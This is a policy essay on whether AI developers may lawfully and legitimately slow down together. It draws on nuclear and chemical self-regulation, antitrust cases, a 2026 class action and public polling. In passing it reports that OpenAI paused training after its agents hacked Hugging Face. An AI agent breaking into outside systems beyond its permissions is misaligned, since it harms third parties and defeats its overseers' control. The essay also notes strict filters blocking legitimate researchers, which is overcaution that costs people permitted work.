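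In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident turned the public against every nuclear company, even those that had done nothing wrong, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants inspect each site roughly every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The institute doesn't publish the grades, but it has shown them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a company with a poor grade has to face its peers.

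The operators also share one another's losses. Most of them insure their plants through a company they jointly own, which considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. If an accident at any reactor is costly enough, federal law can require the owner of every other reactor to contribute more than $100 million towards compensation.

Even so, the institute could not always make a member change. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had ordered the plant to close.

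The industry's record did improve. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The institute probably deserves part of the credit, but regulators also became stricter and equipment improved.

AI developers would find it harder to lend each other inspectors than American electricity companies did in the 1980s. Those companies were mostly regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by teaching its methods to one in Georgia. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn a great deal at Anthropic that Anthropic would want to keep secret. Inspectors who work for none of the companies would avoid that problem.

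### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. Members had to adopt them, but at first the programme did not require outside inspection, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

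In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They used the emissions that American chemical plants report to the government, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need to improve their reputations. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, such a programme attracts members who want a better reputation without improving their performance.

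Two later studies, published in 2013 by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, found that Responsible Care raised members' toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut their accidents by more than half. This could be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, makes the news and hurts the whole industry's reputation, while gradual pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may not know where it came from. The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the 2000s.

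By this comparison, voluntary agreements among AI developers are most likely to work against sudden disasters that people can trace to a particular model. A deadly outbreak planned with the help of a chatbot would hurt every developer, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator. An AI agent's attack on a foreign power grid might have the same effect. Job losses are more like pollution, because they build up slowly and nobody can trace most of them to one developer. The same is true of a rival government's growing fear of falling permanently behind.

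Developers could agree in advance to share the losses from a disaster, as the nuclear operators did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* proposes that a few major developers insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Such an insurer would have reason to inspect its members, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Nobody has the accident records needed to price insurance against an AI catastrophe with confidence, either. The proposal relies on a law requiring developers to buy the insurance, because they are unlikely to set up such an insurer by themselves.

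## Whether competition law allows developers to slow down together

An agreement to delay new AI models could be illegal in the United States even if it made everyone safer. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals from agreeing to do some things that each may do alone. In November, Anthropic was free to postpone its next main training run by six weeks. If it had first agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would wait, their customers might have had grounds to sue.

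### Why courts distrust agreements to hold back

Suppose a new model would be worth $10 a month more than the old one to each of 20 million subscribers. If one company holds its model back for six months, its subscribers can switch to a rival, but if every company agrees to do so, they have no rival to switch to and together lose $1.2 billion. The companies also save the cost of hurrying, so they would have a reason to agree on a delay whether or not the model was dangerous, and a delay for safety can look just like a cartel to outsiders.

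Such agreements can also make products less safe, because companies often compete on safety, as the sellers in Tsoy's model do.

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts have developed two main tests. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' intentions. For most other agreements, they use the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025) applies both tests to AI developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

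If OpenAI and Google agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, the agreement would probably be illegal per se, even if they spent all the extra money on safety research. If they instead built a test for dangerous capabilities together, a court would look at the effects on competition.

Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to a limit on output when rivals have to cooperate for the product to exist. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court noted that teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules, though it still struck down the limits on broadcasts. The comparison doesn't help AI developers much, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals. They would have to persuade a judge that nobody can sell a safe model unless developers coordinate.

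The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce these rules. Private plaintiffs normally recover three times their losses, so the companies in the example above could owe $3.6 billion.

European law is similar but gives companies more room to argue that an agreement benefits society. It forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts agreements that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to let washing-machine makers with over 90 per cent of European sales stop making their least efficient models. It counted the reduction in pollution as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills. AI developers could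 try a similar argument about safety.

Developers who agreed to slow down together could not count on winning a competition case in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Europe's top antitrust official thinks that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. American companies that sell in Europe have to obey European rules, so an exemption from Congress would not be enough to protect a worldwide slowdown.

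### From sharing warnings to delaying models

Companies that warn one another about biological threats take little legal risk. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that it has banned a user who wanted help with a pathogen, both can still sell what they like at any price. Felstead doubts that sharing incident reports would raise serious antitrust concerns, and thinks courts might uphold most safety collaboration of this kind.

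Developers who discuss safety problems risk breaking competition law if they also share commercially sensitive information. A conversation about a new jailbreak might reveal when an unreleased model will go on sale, and rivals who know each other's launch dates can slow down without agreeing to. The companies should also decide separately whether to ban a suspicious user, because an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer can be an illegal boycott.

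A common safety test is somewhat riskier because it affects what companies sell. If companies only publish the results, customers can compare models more easily, which helps competition. But companies can use a safety standard to shut out a rival. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model safety code. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court rejected the steel makers' defence that this was protected lobbying.

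Frontier developers could put open-weight developers at a similar disadvantage by writing a test that only a model on a company's own servers could pass. They might have a good reason, since anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but they would need evidence that the test measured a real danger. Their legal risk would be greater if they also promised not to release any model that failed, because customers would have fewer models to choose from.

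Delaying new models is the riskiest of the three agreements because it directly limits output. How much risk the companies take depends on why each of them stops. Felstead works through the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's plan for a joint pause:

- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is little risk because nobody has agreed to anything.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, since a court could treat it as an output limit and condemn it per se.
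- If they all hire the same auditor, one company's failed test still reduces the others' output. But an independent auditor with objective tests gives them a better argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey do not violate antitrust law.

This order is awkward for supporters of pacing because the agreements that bind the companies most tightly do the most to solve a collective-action problem but also carry the greatest legal risk.

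### Engineers who said that competition was dangerous

Developers would probably reply that they slowed down to protect the public. The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do careless work, and that people would die in badly designed buildings.

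The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. If danger were a defence, the makers of cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts could all form cartels, because any of these products can kill people if companies make them badly.

The same reasoning applies to the main argument for pacing, that competition forces each developer to take risks that none would choose on its own. That argument is very close to the one the Court refused to consider, though an economist may find it convincing. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not weigh a lower risk of a pandemic against higher prices or slower progress.

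Lawyers disagree about how broadly the 1978 decision applies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the opinions of unnamed antitrust experts on whether developers need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. One thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thinks the rule of reason can already handle legitimate cooperation.

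The decision does not make every joint safety measure illegal. The Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition, and developers could argue that a shared test does so by letting customers compare models. The engineers' rule also covered every project, however simple, whereas developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a particular test. That limit would make the pause look less like a cartel, but it might not make it legal, because the Court objected to the type of argument as well as the breadth of the rule. The Supreme Court has never had to decide whether companies may cooperate to prevent a catastrophe that could kill millions of people.

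### Carmakers accused of delaying pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces air pollution. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against smog, in which they shared patents without charging one another. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would install new equipment before the others.

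Events in California made the accusation plausible. In early 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices made by outside companies, so 1966 models would need one. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled in September 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to restrain competition in developing or installing pollution controls, and to license their existing patents on such equipment free of charge. Because they settled, no court decided whether they had broken the law, which makes the case a weaker precedent than the engineers' case.

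The carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that protected the public, whereas supporters of pacing want AI developers to delay the product that might cause the harm. The case is more relevant as a warning about agreements on safeguards. Strict biological filters turn away paying customers, so developers might be tempted to agree that nobody will tighten its filters until everyone is ready. The most careful company would then have to wait for the slowest, as the government said had happened with exhaust controls. A minimum standard avoids this problem if it leaves every company free to do more.

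The case also shows how outsiders can expose a false excuse for delay. Companies outside the alleged conspiracy had built some controls, which showed California that controls were possible earlier. If all the leading AI developers joined a slowdown, customers and regulators would have fewer ways to check whether a delay was necessary.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

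The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They trace the coordination back to the employees' joint statement in July. The harm they allege is that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

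The first difficulty for anyone challenging a slowdown in court will be proving that the developers agreed to it. Companies are allowed to react to one another's announcements, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour is not enough on its own to show a conspiracy. Altman's only firm promise was to admit independent evaluators, which does not limit output, and Hassabis left the details open. The July statement asks for government action, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby the government together.

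Private discussions could matter more than the public statements. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Discussions of testing methods alone would help the plaintiffs very little, but messages about when each company planned to release its next model would make their case far stronger.

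The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. Anthropic delayed a training run in November, but it presented the delay as its own decision, and subscribers had not yet gone without a model they would otherwise have had.

None of the four companies had answered Huamani's request for comment by the day after the filing. Their chief executives had already taken different positions on the law. Amodei asked the government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. There appears to have been no ruling by early December, so the claims remain allegations.

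### What the authorities have said

American officials have been wary but have not declared a joint slowdown illegal. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted the United States to be an AI "giant" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". In September a senior official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to the news report that also quoted the European antitrust chief.

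FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was more hostile. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports his view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. He called this a personal opinion, so it does not settle what the FTC would do, but a company considering a joint delay would be unwise to count on the agency's sympathy.

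### Guidance, exemptions and the Defense Production Act

Uncertainty about the law can deter companies from cooperating even where cooperation is legal, because they may prefer to avoid the cost of an investigation. Felstead sets out several ways to reduce this uncertainty, which offer very different amounts of protection.

The antitrust agencies could act fastest. The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidance on collaboration between competitors until they withdrew it in December 2024. It included "safety zones" for agreements they presumed lawful, such as joint research where at least three other independent research efforts were close substitutes. There are so few frontier developers that an agreement among the leading ones would rarely qualify. Felstead wants new guidance with a safe harbour for AI safety. But guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so it would not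 have prevented the September lawsuit.

A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter". The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention. Several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll favour such letters or other guidance, and nearly all oppose a special exemption from Congress. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose these experts and doesn't say how many there were, so the poll is weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think.

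Congress could give stronger protection by extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research. The Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies are liable only for the actual loss, which would reduce the damages in the earlier example from $3.6 billion to $1.2 billion. The Act probably covers joint safety testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, if they are transparent, time-limited and open to review.

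A narrower exemption could cover only information sharing. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance on the risks of frontier models. The drafted exemption would suit biological threat reports well, but it would not clearly protect a promise to delay a model.

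The Defense Production Act might protect such a promise. Section 708 lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry "to help provide for the national defense", and companies that carry them out have a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this option only as a subject for future work, but it has precedents. In 2020, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment during the pandemic. The antitrust authorities are involved in the process, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.

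Official encouragement without such a process gives little protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices, although they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it carries much less risk. But President Trump's signature would probably not protect the companies if they used their regular meetings on safety standards to negotiate release dates.

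Some senators tried to go further by attaching an antitrust exemption for AI to defence legislation, Gold (2026) reported on September 17 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

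Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If Congress passed the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November, each company could slow down by obeying the law, without an agreement with its rivals.

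### Biology, geopolitics and jobs as legal justifications

No court has decided whether any of the three harms could justify a slowdown by AI developers, so any comparison between them is an inference from older cases and statutes.

Of the three risks, biological misuse is the easiest to address under existing law, mostly because the most effective measures against it hardly restrict competition. Companies can exchange warnings and run common tests without delaying any model. A joint promise to hold back a model that fails a biological test would be harder to defend, because most of the people it protects are not the companies' customers, and a court that followed the engineers' case closely might not count the benefit to them. But Congress could write a narrow exemption for such a promise, since an outside tester can check a model for a specific dangerous capability and the delay can end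 once the safeguards pass.

Reducing instability between great powers would be a poor defence in court for developers who slow down together. A judge has no good way to decide whether slower American AI development would calm the Chinese government, and would probably leave that question to the president and Congress. The Defense Production Act fits this harm better because it concerns national defence. However, the president would have to believe that slowing down makes the country safer, and senior members of the Trump administration have treated the American lead as the best protection.

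Of the reasons for restricting output, protecting jobs is probably the hardest to defend. The client in the earlier translator example saves $40 because AI does the work more cheaply, and competition law exists largely to protect such savings. Developers who agreed to delay a model so that translators could keep their clients would be arguing, much as the engineers did, that customers should pay more because competition hurts people. They also could not easily call the delay a matter of national defence.

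Workers themselves have more freedom to bargain over automation. American law has exempted ordinary union activity from antitrust rules since 1914. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios use AI.

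## Whether companies should be the ones to decide

Even if Congress let developers slow down together, they might not be the right ones to set the pace. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomes deliberate pacing but wrote in September that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

Developers who talk about slowing down could be making any of four claims:

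- They may restrain themselves, by slowing their own work or refusing a customer.
- They must restrain themselves, and do wrong if they carry on.
- They may set terms for others, such as newcomers and open-weight developers.
- They may ask governments to set terms.

A company's decision to restrain itself is the easiest kind to defend. No law requires it to release its best model, and American courts rarely overrule directors who give up short-term profit for a reason that could plausibly benefit the company. Companies, like anyone else, may also ask for laws. The disputes are mostly about whether companies have a duty to stop, whether they may bind others, and how far governments should trust the laws they propose.

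### How a slowdown could pay

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Cory Doctorow (2026) thinks the leading AI companies are afraid of each other rather than of their products, because customers can easily switch chatbots. After one major Claude update, many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Anthropic almost overnight. A company that has just paid to train a model therefore can't rely on it to earn the money back, because a rival will soon release a better one. The companies could avoid this by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and customers could still turn to Chinese open-weight models. Doctorow suspects that warnings about superintelligence are a way to get the government to remove both obstacles.

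EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists other ways the companies could benefit. A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, and give the companies a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. Expensive safety standards could also keep smaller competitors out.

If meeting a standard costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40 per cent for a start-up that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid this disparity by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But such an exemption would not help open-weight developers if the standard required control over a model after its release.

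The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz worries that a few frontier companies will dominate the AI industry. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses this danger and the push to restrict open models. According to Metatrends' *The Future Cannot Be Paused*, Horowitz also thinks that restricting AI amounts to restricting mathematics, and that secrecy about nuclear physics failed because the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling uranium and plutonium, and the equivalent for AI would be to control chips.

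David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar complaint in July. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his view that calling Chinese open models "tainted" by theft would hurt the American companies that build on them, such as Thinking Machines and Cursor. Horowitz's firm has invested in both, so critics of the leading companies have interests too. Joe Lonsdale's criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he has invested in Anthropic. He warns that the rules it and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly with too much power over public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

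Most companies' positions on a slowdown also match their interests. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is trying to catch up, rejects a coordinated slowdown, and so does Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips. Elon Musk fits this pattern less well, since he supports a slowdown although SpaceXAI is not in the lead.

### What a self-interested warning is worth

A company can profit from a warning that is true, but its motive affects how much the warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that some danger is serious. If companies would warn about it 90 per cent of the time when it is serious, and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise your estimate only to 27 per cent. If they would warn only 10 per cent of the time when it isn't serious, a warning should raise your estimate to 69 per cent.

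False warnings are more likely if they are good for business. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. Actions that cost a company money are therefore better evidence than essays. Anthropic's record is mixed. It released more capable models within days of its June post about a pause, but delayed a training run in November.

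Anthropic's sale of shares is a harder case. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. He writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". But a share sale is a poor measure of sincerity, because the money can pay for safety work as well as faster development. The Guardian reported in September that OpenAI had delayed its own listing, yet Karpf trusts its chief executive, Sam Altman, less than Amodei.

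It is safer to rely on evidence that the companies don't control, such as payroll records and government surveys on jobs, or Active Site's laboratory trial on biological misuse. The trial's main result was less alarming than the companies' precautions would suggest. There is no comparable evidence on whether AI makes war between great powers more likely, so companies' claims about that risk carry more weight than they should.

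### Why they don't simply stop

The most common criticism of the employees' July statement, according to The AI Daily Brief, was that they wanted the government to do what they could do themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, summed up their request as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Zuckerberg also thinks every company can already move at whatever pace safety requires.

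Wanting a rule that binds everyone is consistent with declining to follow it alone. People who vote for higher taxes don't usually send the government extra money. A company that stops alone may also just lose its customers to a less careful rival. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

But a quarter of the benefit is still worth having, and the companies have shown that they can tolerate some delay. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its delay, and OpenAI paused training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Fear of losing the market is therefore a reasonable excuse for refusing to pause for a year, but a poor one for refusing to pause for a few weeks. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he leaves that judgment to the company and doesn't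 say what evidence would change its mind.

Whether a company has a duty to stop depends on how it contributes to the harm. A chemist who suspects that a customer wants to poison someone must refuse the sale, even if the shop next door would sell the same thing. If a model would give a terrorist useful help, its developer is in the chemist's position. But if the harm comes from the speed of the whole industry, as with job losses, one company stopping may change very little. Its duty is then more plausibly to help establish a rule for all companies.

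### Whether an industry can police itself

Karpf mainly objects that the AI industry should not regulate itself at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If evaluators were paid as much as Anthropic's employees, they would depend on the same funders as the company.

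He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. That example supports his worry about money better than his call for government force, because American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. Enron chose and paid Andersen, and in 2000 it paid the firm more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded by limiting the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and by creating a public board to inspect auditors.

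Legal backing also fails if the regulator relies too much on the company. EconoTimes cites the Boeing 737 Max as a case where competition led a company to hide a product's limitations. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that would fall between self-regulation and a government agency. According to Huamani, it would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. The industry would probably fund the new body so that it could afford good engineers and enough computing power. The stockbrokers' regulator has authority because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and a government commission approves its rules. Without those two features, the AI body would be open to Karpf's objection.

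Karpf also accuses Amodei of supporting only regulation that helps Anthropic, such as laws that make its rivals adopt tests it already runs. This fairly described much of what Anthropic had supported by September. It fits the November proposals less well, because Amodei wants a legal speed limit stricter than the one Anthropic observes voluntarily.

OpenAI's record is less consistent. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state regulation, but by September 2026 it supported mandatory national safety requirements and said it would keep supporting state laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, and Horowitz's firm were also early donors to Leading the Future, a political group whose first target was Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker who had sponsored an AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026, and companies are now spending money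 to influence who writes the laws as well as asking for them.

### Expertise and authority

Musk doubts that governments know enough to take over these decisions. He told the Economist that officials without deep technical understanding would struggle to judge whether a model should be released, and suggested giving competitors a week or two to review it. Competitors would look hard for faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them and delay the release, and they might learn their rival's secrets.

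AI companies know far more than officials about their own models, but that is a reason to make them disclose what they know rather than to let them decide. Drug companies also know more than anyone about their drugs, and American law makes them hand over their trial results and lets a public agency decide. AI companies also cause some of the gap in knowledge themselves. Anthropic, for example, removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's published assessment. Its reasons for keeping that evidence from rivals don't apply to a government reviewer who can keep it confidential.

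Governments can also act quickly when they want to. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* notes that in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic turn off two models and OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. Techdirt considers the policy crude and reports that the National Security Agency found Anthropic's models useful at the time. These interventions show that the government can step in, but a sudden order from the executive is very different from a law that elected representatives have debated.

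Passing such a law takes time, so companies may need to act first. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". The time limit matters because restraint that ends on a fixed date, or when a law takes effect, leaves the decision to the legislature. Companies would take that decision away from it if they offered restraint in return for weaker laws. The White House accord has no penalties, so it would do harm if it led Congress to believe that the problem was solved.

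Sacks would rely on product liability instead of requiring approval before a release. New European rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, make software companies pay for certain damage from defective products even if they were not careless. The advantage of liability is that courts, not companies, decide what went wrong. It could work for an accident whose victims can trace it to one model, but it would work badly for a pandemic, which could cost more than any company owns. It would hardly help with unemployment or war, because losing work to a cheaper competitor is not normally a legal injury, and nobody could prove in court that a product launch had frightened the Chinese government.

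### What people have told pollsters

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Even so, 58 per cent were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent were more worried that it would go too far.

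In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. That is strong support for accepting some delay for the sake of safety, but people might feel differently about a delay that companies arranged among themselves.

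Neither pollster asked who should set the pace, and both surveys predate the Hugging Face incident and the calls for a slowdown in 2026. At most, they suggest that the public wants rules and would not readily trust the companies to write them.

### Refusing a customer and choosing a nation's course

Developers don't need public approval to refuse to help someone make a biological weapon. If they agree to block such requests, or to warn each other about the people who send them, they are doing together what each should do anyway. But strict filters such as Claude Fable 5's also block legitimate researchers, so part of the decision belongs to the public. Patients have as much right as Anthropic to a say in how much medical research to give up for a lower risk of an attack, and a government could at least decide which researchers qualify for access.

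Relations between great powers are much further from a company's ordinary business. A developer can report incidents honestly and stop boasting that its models will bring permanent dominance. But if American developers agreed to slow down, they could use up much of the country's lead over China. Everyone in the United States and its allies would live with the consequences of a decision that no elected official had approved. The speed of economic change is a public decision for the same reason. It involves weighing the interests of workers who lose their jobs against those of patients waiting for new drugs, and companies have no special insight into how to do that.

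Supporters of pacing can reply that developers already make these decisions, since racing ahead also changes the strategic balance and the labour market without a public vote. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks full speed is neutral. But when companies choose their speeds separately, customers can leave and rivals can try something else. A joint decision removes those checks, so it needs others, such as a law that authorises it, an end date and a public body that can overrule it.

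On jobs, Anthropic has mostly limited itself to making requests, since its economic framework leaves any limits on how fast AI displaces workers to the government.
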